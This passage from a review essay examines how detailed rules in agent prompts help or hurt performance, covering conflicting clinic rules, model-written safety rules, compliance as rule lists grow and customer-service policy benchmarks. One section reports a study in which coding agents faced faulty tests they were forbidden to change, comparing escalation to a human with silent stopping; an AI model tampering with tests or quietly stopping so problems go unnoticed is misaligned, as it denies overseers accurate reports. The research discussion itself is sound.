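Because the same agent ran with and without the rules, the drop is fairly good evidence that the rules hurt its performance. But Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for the drop and don't trace the lost tasks to particular rules. Their program also blocks the action whenever a rule's condition holds, while an agent may ignore the same rule in a prompt.

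In a later test, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, wrote their rules in ordinary language and had the agent itself judge, after each action, whether something harmful had happened. The rules raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks, each closely modelled on a dangerous one. In one task, for example, the agent put a potato in the microwave instead of a fork. The result is encouraging, but 50 tasks is a small test. Rules that misfired in 3% of tasks, as in the battery example, would still have a 22% chance of getting through all 50 without a false alarm.

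### A clinic prompt whose rules conflict

Each rule in a prompt can be sensible while two of them together are impossible to follow. Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson (2025), in *GPT-5 prompting guide*, OpenAI's advice to developers on that model, give an example that looks consistent at first glance. OpenAI wrote the prompt for an imaginary assistant that books medical appointments. The assistant sorts patients by urgency: it should find an appointment within two hours for Red cases, 24 hours for Orange, three days for Yellow and seven days for Green. Four of its rules, paraphrased, are:

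1. Always look up the patient's profile before taking any other action.
2. If the symptoms indicate high urgency, tell the patient to call 911 immediately, before any scheduling step.
3. Never book an appointment unless the chart records the patient's explicit consent.
4. In Red and Orange cases, book the earliest same-day slot as the first action, without contacting the patient.

Suppose a patient writes that they have crushing chest pain. Rule 1 requires a database look-up before anything else, while rule 2 requires an immediate message about 911. Rule 4 puts the booking first and forbids the agent to contact the patient, so the agent can't send that message. The booking also breaks rule 3 unless the patient's consent is already in the chart, and checking the chart first would break rule 4 by delaying the booking.

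The guide points out the conflicts between rules 3 and 4 and between rules 1 and 2. To fix the first, OpenAI changed rule 4 so that the agent books the slot after informing the patient. This removes the ban on contact but doesn't require the patient's consent, so the two rules would still conflict for an agent that takes rule 3 literally.

To fix the second conflict, OpenAI added an exception so that in an emergency the model skips the look-up and goes straight to the advice about 911. This edge-case rule is useful because it settles which of two existing rules takes priority. A high-level instruction to put urgent safety advice before every administrative step would settle the same conflict and also cover rule 4.

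According to Kotha and colleagues, contradictions can hurt GPT-5's performance more than other models' because it follows instructions so closely. Another model might pick one of two conflicting rules at random, but GPT-5 uses reasoning tokens to look for a way to satisfy both. With the clinic prompt, it might look for a reading in which a look-up doesn't count as a scheduling step, or a two-second delay still counts as "immediately". This reasoning delays the response to the patient with chest pain.

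The explanation is plausible, but the guide doesn't report how often GPT-5 mishandled the clinic's emergencies or how many tokens the fixes saved. It does mention, also without figures, that several early users found contradictions in their own prompts and that removing them greatly improved performance.

Conflicts of this kind seem to be common in real prompts. *Arbiter* (2026) presents a tool for finding them. The tool divided the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into 56 blocks and found 21 patterns of interference. It also checks for redundant overlaps and unclear priorities, so probably fewer than 21 were outright contradictions. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) reports that Dos Santos and colleagues found six recurring faults in rule files, including conflicting instructions.

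Conflicts between instructions can easily arise as a prompt grows. A prompt with 56 blocks contains 1,540 pairs that might conflict, and a 57th block adds 56 more. An author who adds a line after a complaint is unlikely to compare it with everything already there. But counting conflicts in a prompt doesn't show that they change what an agent does.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), the one controlled experiment here, tested whether a leading coding agent followed one target instruction. It found little effect from varying the size of the instruction files, the position of the instruction, how the text was split into files, or whether the files conflicted. Its largest comparisons could rule out effects larger than about 6 percentage points. However, the target instruction was deliberately trivial, so the finding may not extend to rules with conditions, like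 the clinic's. Following one instruction is also easier than choosing well between two that conflict.

### Instructions that replace a better default

When a prompt doesn't address a situation, a model still tends to act in a particular way. Developers train models to follow instructions, so an explicit rule usually overrides this default. That helps if the rule is better than the default, but the person writing the rule often doesn't know what the model would have done without it.

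*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from software repair. Each task contained a real bug and a faulty test that no correct repair could pass, and the prompts forbade the agent to change the tests. Zhang compared two prompts that offered the same seven types of response, including stopping and escalating to a human. One, written by Zhang, let the agent decide what to do about a faulty test. The other, adapted from an existing benchmark, told the agent to stop if it found one.

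With the same tools, Claude Fable 5.1 escalated to a human in all 6 runs under the open wording and in none of the 7 runs under the wording that told it to stop. It left the tests alone in all 13 runs. So if the instruction to stop was meant to prevent tampering with tests, it was unnecessary for Fable, and it may have kept the developers from getting a warning.

Chance would produce such a clean split only about once in 1,700 times, so the prompt almost certainly caused it. It is less certain that the stop instruction was responsible. Zhang considers it the crucial difference, but the benchmark prompt also included a list of working tips and named "STOP" as the normal way to finish a task, while Zhang's prompt had extra language about staying within an authorised scope. Zhang describes the runs under the open wording as an archived baseline, not as half of a clean ablation. A cleaner test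 would add or remove only the stop instruction.

Stopping isn't always worse than escalating, either. A developer who reads every log will find the faulty test whichever way the run ends. But when hundreds of agents run overnight, a plain stop may look like any other finished job, while an escalation alerts somebody to the problem.

Written instructions can also lead an agent to ignore evidence, and a false description can mislead it as badly as a bad rule. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examines files that have gone out of date. It distinguishes rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit", from descriptions, such as "We use print for progress messages", which an agent could check by reading the code. The study attributes the problem to training that treats both as instructions, which leads agents to trust an outdated description over the code. Its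 remedy is a single sentence that an agent's makers can add to the system prompt.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, saw a milder form of displacement. Kotha and colleagues report that its prompt included the instruction "Be THOROUGH when gathering information." This had helped older models, which tended to gather too little. GPT-5 was already thorough, and on small tasks the instruction often led it to search repeatedly for things it already knew. After Cursor softened the wording, the model chose better between searching and relying on its own knowledge.

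Cursor also had the opposite problem, as GPT-5 sometimes interrupted long tasks to ask the user what to do. Part of the solution was to tell the model that users would see its edits as proposals they could reject or undo, which made asking first less necessary. These are a customer's observations, without published scores. Still, because Cursor changed the wording of one instruction for one model, the cause is easier to identify than in a comparison of two entirely different prompts.

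The same instruction can therefore have a different effect when a model's default behavior changes. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise" when they move to GPT-6.2 Astra, because that model already writes more concisely than its predecessors.

### Rules written from a few failures

A single failure is compatible with many rules. After the restrictive prompt mishandled the smoking lamp, the shop could have written any of these:

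- Do not create return labels for this lamp.
- Do not create return labels for goods with damaged batteries.
- Do not create return labels for goods that cannot safely travel.
- Do not create return labels for faulty goods.

All four rules would keep the damaged lamp out of the post, but they differ on cases the shop hasn't seen yet. The first would allow a torch with a swollen battery to be posted, and the last would refuse a label for a kettle with a loose handle. The record of the lamp case isn't enough to determine which rule is best. That requires understanding why the lamp was dangerous, or having contrasting cases in which a faulty product should get a label.

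Larger models write better rules than the small ones Ray and Goyal tested, but they make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, to write safety rules for their program. To get rules for agents that run code, they gave o1 a description of the agent and its tools, three sample rules, and 75 risky cases out of 750. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases.

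Some of the misses came from rules that were too specific to the examples. o1's rules to prevent the deletion of important configuration files recognised only the files and directories named in its examples, so they didn't protect similar files.

For the household agent, o1 also made the opposite mistake. It turned the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a ban on all pouring, which would stop the agent from watering a houseplant. The hand-written rule instead checks whether the object underneath can safely get wet, and that rule alone stopped 96 dangerous scenarios. But it relies on a list of permitted objects, so it also blocks pouring onto any harmless object missing from the list. This might explain a few of the safe tasks that the agent lost.

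Overfitting doesn't explain the ban on pouring, which follows the vague guideline almost exactly. It also can't explain the mistakes in a third test, on a self-driving car, because o1 saw the traffic laws but no examples of violations. To prevent collisions, o1 wrote a rule that stopped the car suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres. The hand-written rule instead adjusts the distances for following, yielding and overtaking once another vehicle is within ten metres. Another of o1's rules was too narrow. The car was breaking a 30 km/h limit in fog and rain, but the rule applied the limit only in the fast lane.

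Wang and colleagues conclude that people should state their requirements more precisely, which supports adding detail in some places. The useful detail in the pouring rule is the condition that makes pouring safe. A longer list of forbidden objects would not have replaced that condition, because the list could always omit a new object.

The success rates for the household agent are hard to interpret. The paper describes 95.56% both as the precision of o1's rules (the share of blocked cases that were dangerous) and as the share of dangerous cases that the rules blocked. The second measure is normally called recall, but the paper gives recall as 70.96%. The examples of bad rules are more informative than the totals.

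Xiao and colleagues found the same two kinds of error when GPT-5 wrote rules for their system from three sample rules and some examples of risky tasks, without anyone correcting its work. The rules detected 96% of incidents for the household agent, 89% for a web-browsing agent, and 85% for a code-running agent. But a check for "put metal fork in microwave" misses other dangerous objects, while "microwave may cause a fire hazard" doesn't specify the danger and could raise an alarm over the potato. A rule about metal in a running microwave would avoid both problems. Some of the remedies GPT-5 prescribed were also impossible, such as restoring a permanently deleted file.

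The researchers say the abstract rules increase false alarms, but their main results don't include a count of false alarms for the model-written rules. The 50 safe tasks, which produced no misfires, tested the hand-written rules.

In both studies, people diagnosed overfitting by reading rules that had failed. Their diagnosis is convincing for the configuration-file and microwave rules, whose wording repeats the examples. But neither study tested whether changing the number or variety of examples improved the rules. Both also used the rules as separate safety checks, so the effects might be weaker in a system prompt.

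### Does naming a rare case make a model see it too often?

A rule about forged receipts reminds the agent of forgery every time it handles a refund, even when the customer is honest. If this makes the agent more suspicious, it could wrongly reject more honest customers. Suppose one request in a thousand involves a forgery, and the rule leads the agent to reject 2% of honest customers. The agent would then turn away about 20 honest customers for every forger it faced.

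There is some evidence that naming a thing makes a model more likely to mention it. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes this effect for forbidden topics. A model told to discuss British universities and avoid American ones may bring up the American ones because the instruction named them. The researchers trained a model to avoid any topic the prompt forbade, which suggests that the problem is at least partly a matter of training.

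*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests bans on single words, using 2,500 prompts. In one example, a model is asked about the capital of France and told not to use the word "Paris", but it often answers "Paris" anyway. The ban clearly lowered the forbidden word's probability when the model complied, but lowered it much less, or not at all, when the model failed. Violations became more common on average as the pressure to produce the word increased, though individual prompts varied widely. This suggests a simpler explanation for some failures, which is that the question makes the forbidden word very likely and the ban is too weak to prevent it.

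In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found that an instruction to avoid an idea immediately made that idea more accessible to the model. The effect grew stronger when the text that followed was longer or related in meaning, while repetition helped the model suppress the idea. They traced part of the effect to a few attention heads in the middle layers, which amplified the forbidden words after earlier layers had suppressed them. An agent's system prompt usually comes before a lot of related text, such as customer messages and look-up results, which resembles the conditions where the effect was strongest. However, the experiment measured words, not an agent's actions.

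An agent that can't avoid the word "forgery" might still judge receipts accurately, and avoiding the word wouldn't stop it from rejecting honest customers. The cyber-defence model that avoided restoring machines is slightly more relevant to decisions, but Castro and colleagues didn't rerun it without the explanation they suspected of causing this.

These experiments justify some caution about long lists of forbidden words and topics, but they don't establish that edge-case rules make agents mistake ordinary cases for rare ones. To test that directly, researchers could give an agent the same few thousand honest refund requests with and without the line about forged receipts, and count how many it refused each time.

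## How many rules can a model follow at once?

There is no single number. In an experiment from July 2026, five models usually followed every rule in a list of ten but almost never every rule in a list of 80. Some of that decline occurs because each added rule is another chance to make a mistake. The rest occurs because models follow each rule less reliably as the list grows. The size of this drop in reliability seems to depend on how often the rules apply and whether they affect one another.

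If a model follows each rule independently with probability 0.99, it follows all *N* rules with probability 0.99ᴺ. That is 90% for 10 rules, 37% for 100 and 20% for 160, even though the model breaks an average of only 1.6 of the 160 rules per answer. So a low share of perfect answers doesn't by itself show that adding rules made the model worse at following any one of them.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment by Harada and colleagues (2025) that shows both effects. GPT-4o followed a single instruction about the form of its answer 94% of the time. With ten instructions, it followed each one 85% of the time and all ten 21% of the time. If the rate for each instruction had stayed at 94%, the model would have followed all ten 54% of the time. A steady rate of 85% would give 20%, close to the observed 21%. Compounding accounts for 40 points of the drop from 94% to 21%,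 and lower compliance with each instruction accounts for the other 33.

These experiments measure whether a model follows its rules, not whether it makes good decisions. The refund agent that turns away the customer with the smoking lamp would get full marks, because it follows its seven-step prompt perfectly. Following rules can also make a model worse at its task. In a 2026 study by Mittal that Kutomanov describes, one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 93% to 27% when it also had to follow a rule about the form of its answer.

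### From 10 rules to 160

Earlier studies found that compliance falls as instructions are added, but they used short lists, such as one to five constraints or 3 to 20 required words. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tested much longer lists by asking 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. At 500, even the best models included only 68% of them. Some models were almost flawless up to a point and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily from the start.

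In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, and mainly counted the essays that followed every rule. Five rules appeared in every prompt: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. Eliav ran 20 trials of every combination of model, number of rules, format and placement, for a total of 4,800 essays.

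| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 40 rules, from compounding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 28% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 12% |

No model produced a perfect answer with 120 or 160 rules. The last column shows the expected share of perfect answers at 40 rules if the model followed each rule as reliably as it did with ten. It is the ten-rule figure raised to the fourth power.

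Assuming errors on different rules are independent, Sonnet 5 would have produced 77% perfect answers at 40 rules if it had kept following each rule about 99.4% of the time. It produced 24%, which implies that its compliance with each rule fell to about 96.5%. Qwen 27B, the weakest model at ten rules, stayed close to the result expected from constant per-rule compliance, so the compounding of errors across more rules could explain nearly all of its decline.

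The comparison probably understates the loss, because the average rule gets easier as the list grows, which should have raised compliance. The five fixed rules are harder than the rules about words, and they make up half of a ten-rule list but only 3% of a 160-rule list. Eliav found the same collapse by 80 rules when counting only the five fixed ones, so the extra rules made those five harder to satisfy.

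This could happen even if the models remembered the fixed rules, because all the rules apply to the same essay, and the more words an essay must contain, the harder it is to keep within its word limit. Kutomanov considers this interaction between rules the main weakness of such tests, and gives an example from code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a limit of 79 characters per line 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time alongside five other style rules. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the figures were 99% and 20%. Six rules is a short list, so the combination must have made the code harder to write.

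Eliav wrote the rules as a Markdown list, plain text, continuous prose and a table, and the format made little consistent difference. For Sonnet, Haiku and Qwen 27B, the share of rules followed never differed by much more than two percentage points between Markdown and plain text. Qwen 35B did better with plain text at most list lengths, including by 4.8 points at 160 rules. The exception was Gemini Flash. With 40 rules, the share it followed was 18 points lower when they were in prose than when they were in plain text. Many of its failed replies contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model checking its rules.

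Placement mattered about as much as format, but its effect varied by model. At 160 rules, the share of rules followed rose 6.6 points for Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B when the list was moved from the system prompt to the user's message. It fell 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and showed no clear change for Sonnet. A builder who switches models would therefore have to retest placement. No format or placement prevented the collapse by 80 rules.

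### Rules that don't compete with each other

Kutomanov designed a task in which obeying one rule never makes another harder to obey. The model receives a meaningless text made of nouns, along with a list of rules. Each rule replaces every occurrence of one word with another, such as "lake" with "stone". A program can check every replacement separately. The experiment used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. It produced 642,430 replacements from 2,958 requests.

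Longer lists of rules still lowered performance. Each doubling of the number of rules multiplied the odds of a correct replacement (the chance of a correct one divided by the chance of a wrong one) by about 0.65. This is a drop of 0.43 in the log-odds (95% interval 0.33 to 0.53).

What this does to accuracy depends on the starting point. Suppose a model makes 99% of replacements correctly with one rule, and nothing changes except the length of the list:

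| Rules in the list | Correct replacements, starting from 99% | Starting from 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| 128 | 83.0% | 98.0% |

The formula only covers up to 128 rules because the model lost its place in the text in all nine requests with 256 rules. A rule's position in the list had a separate effect. The model followed the first eight rules about equally well, but its log-odds of following the 65th to 128th rules were roughly another 1.0 lower.

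How often the rules applied mattered much more than how many there were. Going from 1 rule to 128 lowered performance by about 3.0 in log-odds, while going from rare replacements to replacing every word lowered it by about 9.4. With eight rules, the model got about half the replacements right when the text used only eight different words, but nearly all of them right when the text used 64, even though that text was longer.

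This is slightly encouraging for prompts with edge-case rules, which seldom apply. But every rule in the experiment applied somewhere in the text, so the experiment didn't test a list in which most rules are irrelevant to the case at hand.

Kutomanov also gives an "instruction capacity" for GPT-4o mini of 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy, or 18 or 19 if every word needs replacing. The calculation adds up the penalties for every position in the list, but a single replacement incurs only the penalty for its own position. By the study's own formulas, a replacement early in a short text with few other replacements would still be almost certain to succeed with 37 rules. The capacity may be useful for comparing models, but it doesn't mark the length at which a prompt starts to fail.

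### Nested conditions

Ten conditions nested inside one another make different demands on a model than ten separate prohibitions. If the model misjudges a condition near the top of a nested set, it will take the wrong action however well it handles the rest.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, built a test of this called ClevrPolicy. A model sees a picture of simple objects and a written policy based on a decision tree. It checks one condition about the picture, follows the matching branch to the next condition, and continues until it reaches a response. The models worked zero-shot, with the whole policy in the prompt:

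| Model | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98.1% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97.7% | 92.6% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.0% | 32.2% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36.6% | 10.9% | 4.8% |

If each layer reduced the chance of a correct answer by the same factor, as the baseline assumes, Claude 4 Sonnet would score 94% at six layers and Qwen2.5-VL-7B would score 37%. They scored 90% and 13%, so compounding alone doesn't fully explain either result, and the gap is much larger for the smaller model. The smallest model stayed close to its baseline of 5%, as Qwen 27B did in the essay test.

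The comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of nesting and the number of conditions, because deeper trees have more conditions. A complete two-layer tree has three conditions and a six-layer tree has 63, although the model only has to check six of them. Each layer also requires another look at the picture, so some errors may come from the model misreading it. Researchers could isolate the effect of nesting by comparing a six-layer tree with a flat list of the same conditions.

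A second test by the same team is closer to an agent's work. It gives the model 13 tools and 24 rules for using them, some of which depend on the user or the version. Claude 4 Sonnet chose the right tool only 60% of the time. The team didn't run the test with fewer rules, so the result shows that the task is hard but not how much the rules contributed. Kutomanov also cites AgentIF, a 2025 test based on the prompts of real agents, in which the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions. Each instruction contained 12 constraints on average. A model that met each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 12 about 28% of the time.

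### A whole policy or one rule at a time

Real policies also contain exceptions, and a model has to work out which rules they affect. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this by making models act as reviewers. Each model read a conversation between a user and a chatbot, along with a policy, and listed every rule the chatbot had broken. The test contains 1,000 conversations, each with three policies:

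- The first has about 16 independent rules. About half are *distractors*, which concern the same topic as the conversation but don't apply to what happened in it.
- The second adds exceptions, which can excuse a breach, and conditions, which can make a rule stricter. It has about 29 rules.
- The third has about 33 rules with a similar structure, but expresses them in the terms of an invented framework that the model has to learn from the prompt.

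The strictest measure is the *exact-match rate*, the share of cases in which the model's list is completely right. The more lenient *rule matching rate* averages results at four thresholds, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. At threshold τ, a case counts as a match if neither the number of missed rules nor the number of false alarms exceeds (1 − τ) times the number of rules actually broken. If the chatbot broke six rules and the model missed one, the case would pass at 0.7 and 0.8 but fail at 0.9 and 1.0, for a score of 0.5.

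The *rule disagreement rate* is the number of mistakes (misses and false alarms) divided by the number of rules that appear in either the model's list or the correct one. For the same case, it would be 1/6, or 17%.

Zhang and colleagues tested some models in two ways. In the *per-policy* test, the model read the whole policy and produced its list in one go. In the *per-rule* test, the model judged one rule at a time, given the relevant parts of the policy, and the researchers combined the answers. The table gives exact-match rates for GPT-5.5 and for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an OpenAI model built to apply written policies.

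| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | Safeguard, whole policy | Safeguard, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 47.8% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 51.5% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Invented framework | 12.9% | 12.1% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

When the rules were independent, GPT-5.5 did no better judging them separately, so reading 16 at once doesn't seem to have hurt its performance. When the rules had exceptions and conditions, separate judgments raised its score by 16 points and Safeguard's by 40. The paper emphasises GPT-5.5's small average gain in rule matching rate, from 54.2% to 55.5%, but that average obscures the large gain on the policy with exceptions and conditions.

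But the gain may come from how the researchers organised the policy rather than from the shorter list. In the per-rule test, they had already matched the exceptions to the rules, so the model didn't have to. A builder who split up a prompt without doing that work might see no benefit. Judging 29 rules separately also takes 29 model calls per conversation.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop between the first two policies to the exceptions and conditions, but for GPT-5.5 the longer list of rules could explain it. An exact-match rate of 54.0% over 16 rules corresponds to about 96% accuracy on each rule. The same accuracy over 29 rules would give 33%, close to the observed 35.3%. For Safeguard, the same calculation gives 18%, far above its actual 2.0%, so the exceptions and conditions did hurt the smaller model. GPT-5.5 scored only 12.9% on the third policy, where the calculation gives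 28%, so the unfamiliar terms seem to have made each judgment harder.

The mistakes also give some evidence about whether models see rare cases too often. With independent rules, distractors caused few errors. Most models' errors, often more than 90%, involved rules that the conversation gave enough evidence to decide. This suggests that irrelevant rules on the same topic do little harm, at least when there are only eight or so. Exceptions were a bigger problem. A common error was to apply an exception because a single phrase resembled its condition, while overlooking context that ruled it out. Edge-case rules are often exceptions, so this is more direct evidence than the experiments on forbidden words. However, it comes from examining individual failures, without a comparison in which the exceptions were absent.

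Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting improved its rule matching rate when rules interacted, by 5.5 points on the second policy and 14.5 points on the third. It made little difference when rules were independent.

These exact-match rates depend on very accurate labels. Language models wrote the policies and labelled the violations by majority vote, and experts who reviewed samples agreed with them more than 90% of the time. If one label in a hundred were wrong, about a quarter of the 29-rule policies would contain an error, and a perfect reviewer would be marked wrong on those cases. There is also no human score for comparison. The models were judging another chatbot's behaviour, so the results don't show how often they would break the same rules themselves.

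### Is there a best number of rules?

Two papers claim that, past a certain point, more specification makes results worse. Pándy, Lakatos and Hajdu (2025), in *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning*, wrote rules for Qwen3 4B, a small model that answered questions about financial tables by generating Python code. They grouped its wrong answers by type, wrote a rule for one of the largest groups, and kept the rule if it fixed more than half of that group and passed a statistical test. Unlike the obedience tests, their evaluation scored whether the final answer was right.

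| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No added rules | 59.96% |
| One rule | 64.59% |
| Two rules | 67.61% |
| Three rules | 70.82% |
| Further rule about averages | 70.02% |
| Further rule about selecting values | 69.22% |

The researchers conclude that accuracy stops improving or falls once the number of rules passes an optimum, *K*ₒₚₜ. They suggest that early rules fix common errors, while later ones address rare cases and may overload the model or conflict with other rules.

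The first three rules clearly helped on these questions, but the evidence for a decline after three is weak. The two further rules lowered the score by only four and eight answers out of 497. One of them, "To calculate the average, use all relevant years", seems to conflict with an accepted rule that a year's average uses only that year and the one before. That conflict, rather than the number of rules, could have caused the loss. The team may not even have tested four rules together, because the paper's list of prompts shows only three in each of the last two versions.

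Three rules is also unlikely to be the best number elsewhere. The team tested one model on one kind of task, and it wrote the rules from errors on the same 497 questions it used for scoring. One prompt in any set will score highest, so the peak at three doesn't show a limit on how many rules the model can follow, and a different fourth rule might have helped.

Earlier results from the same team are better evidence that small models can be overloaded. A set of rules raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 52.6% to 60.0% but lowered the much smaller Gemma 3n E4B's from 29.8% to 21.3%. Simplifying the prompt then helped four of five small models, including Qwen3 4B, and hurt the fifth. These results don't identify a best number of rules either.

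The other claim comes from Mikinka (2025), in *Universal Conditional Logic*, which proposes a formula for an "Over-Specification Paradox". It gives each prompt a specification level *S* between 0 and 1. Quality rises in a straight line, as *S*/0.509, until *S* reaches 0.509. After that it falls as 1 − 4(*S* − 0.509)². The data are 305 responses from 11 models on a single task, which was to turn mathematical notation into words for a speech program and return them in JSON, a structured data format. The paper places five versions of the prompt on this scale:

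| Version | Specification level | Quality from the formula | Observed quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.30 | 59% | 73% |
| V2 | 0.40 | 78% | 2% |
| V3 | 0.38 | 75% | 86% |
| V4 | 0.35 | 69% | 91% |
| V4.1 | 0.35 | 69% | 100% |

All five lie below 0.509, so the paper has no data from the part of the curve where quality is supposed to fall. The results don't fit the rising part well either. V4 and V4.1 have the same specification level but different results, and V2 should have been the best of the five but was by far the worst.

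Mikinka treats V2 as a catastrophic case of over-specification and excludes it when calculating the formula's average error. V2 was the longest version, at 265 lines, and it often led models to describe the task instead of doing it. It may well have had too much in it, but it was under-specified on the paper's own scale. Its score also isn't comparable with the others, because V2's 2% is the share of answers that were correct, while the other versions' scores are the share that were valid JSON. For V2, 84% of answers were valid JSON.

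The best result also came from adding a restriction. V4.1 is V4 plus an instruction to output only JSON and start immediately with an opening brace. That raised the share of valid answers from 91% to 100%, apparently by fixing the output of one model, Llama 4 Scout.

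## When do detailed rules improve an agent's decisions?

Detailed rules help when they tell an agent something it needs and can't work out for itself. A capable model can guess that a shop accepts returns and that an airline charges for extra bags, but not the 30-day return limit, the $50 bag fee, or which manager may approve an exception, because each company decides these for itself. There is strong evidence that supplying such facts helps, but less evidence that also prescribing the agent's steps does. Even leading models often break detailed rules that they can quote.

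### An action with an undefined name

While writing the prompt for their cyber-defence agent, Castro and colleagues found that the model misinterpreted an action called "Remove" when the prompt didn't define it. In the simulation, this action erases malicious processes from a machine, but the model interpreted it as disconnecting the machine from the network.

That was a reasonable guess, and a more capable model might have made it too, because the name is ambiguous. The mistake matters because an agent that believes "Remove" cuts users off has a reason to avoid one of its gentler ways of getting rid of an attacker.

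The team added short definitions of every action, with sample responses. They mention the mix-up only as an observation and don't report how much the definitions improved the score. Still, the fix is instructive because it leaves the agent free to decide when to use each action. A builder who saw only the bad outcome might have written "Use Remove whenever you see a malicious process." That rule could have corrected the behavior without correcting the agent's misunderstanding of what the action does.

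### Customer service under a written policy

The shop and airline in *τ-bench* have far more of these arbitrary details. In each test, a simulated customer has a goal, such as changing a flight. At the end, a program compares the database of orders or reservations with the state that correct handling would have produced, so an agent that grants a forbidden refund fails even if the conversation was pleasant.

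An agent could infer little of the airline's baggage policy without being told. When two economy passengers check seven bags and the person booking is a gold member, six bags are free and the seventh costs $50. For a regular member, only two are free and the other five cost $250. An agent without the policy would have to guess, and the booking tool wouldn't correct a wrong guess.

An agent with good judgment can still make the wrong decision if it doesn't know the company's rules. When a flight is cancelled, the airline allows a certificate worth $100 per passenger, but only for silver and gold members, business passengers and people with travel insurance. The agent must not offer compensation unless the customer asks for it. The airline is entitled to set these rules even if they are stingy, but a model told only to treat customers fairly would probably offer compensation before being asked,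 and to more people.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a third business, a phone company, where the simulated customer has tools too and can switch off airplane mode or restart the phone when the agent asks. It also includes two versions of the technical-support policy, which makes it one of the few direct tests of adding a procedure to a set of facts. The original version is a manual that explains how mobile service works, lists the possible causes of each problem, and gives the remedy for each cause. The other version adds more specific detail on the workflow for each type of problem.

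They tested GPT-4.1 and o4-mini with both versions in three modes:

- In the default mode, the agent had to diagnose the problem and guide the customer through the repair.
- In the no-user mode, the agent controlled the phone itself.
- In the third mode, the agent received the correct sequence of actions in advance and only had to guide the customer through it.

The workflow version slightly improved results in the first two modes but worsened both models' results in the third. Barres and colleagues suspect that a workflow confuses an agent that already has the right plan. The agent would then have to reconcile two sets of steps, much as GPT-5 had to reconcile the clinic's conflicting rules.

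The manual in this comparison is already detailed, so the comparison doesn't test a high-level prompt. For example, the manual includes instructions to reseat a missing SIM card and to send a locked one to technical support. With those remedies in place, the extra procedure helped only a little.

The tasks also suited a procedure unusually well, because the team built each one from a fixed set of faults and had language models draft the policy from the tasks and their solutions. A real phone company would receive complaints about unlisted faults. A workflow might be less useful there, or might lead the agent to try every listed remedy before admitting that none applied.

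Some of the agents' failures had little to do with the policy. With the original manual, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18% lower when it had to guide a customer than when it controlled the phone, and o4-mini's was 25% lower. A better procedure for diagnosing the fault wouldn't necessarily help an agent explain it to the customer.

Wording can also matter, at least for a small model. In the company blog post *Tau² Benchmark*, Hejman (2025) reports that subtle changes to the policies raised GPT-5-mini's success rate by 22%.

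The original scores are now largely outdated. In 2025, GPT-4.1 completed 74% of the shop tasks, 56% of the airline tasks and 34% of the telecom tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49% of the telecom tasks.

Some of the failures weren't the agents' fault. In 13% of the airline conversations that Barres and colleagues checked, the simulated customer made a mistake that prevented the agent from finishing the task. The *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard for agents, lists known flaws in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions in the policy. The leaderboard's top-ranked agent scores 58.4% on all 50 tasks, while the top score on the other 26 is 83.1%. The latest release of the benchmark includes more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026), so old and new scores may not be comparable.

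Including a fact in a policy doesn't guarantee that the agent can use it. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated artificial policies in which the agent had to work through nested conditions to find each value a tool required. When the policies described three tasks, Qwen-3-32B succeeded 83% of the time with one level of conditions and 68% with three. When they described twelve tasks, its success rate fell from 71% to 11%. The baggage allowance is a similar condition, since it depends on both membership and cabin. The airline has to include it, but can expect the agent to make more mistakes with it than with a flat fee.

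### Handbooks of up to 124 pages

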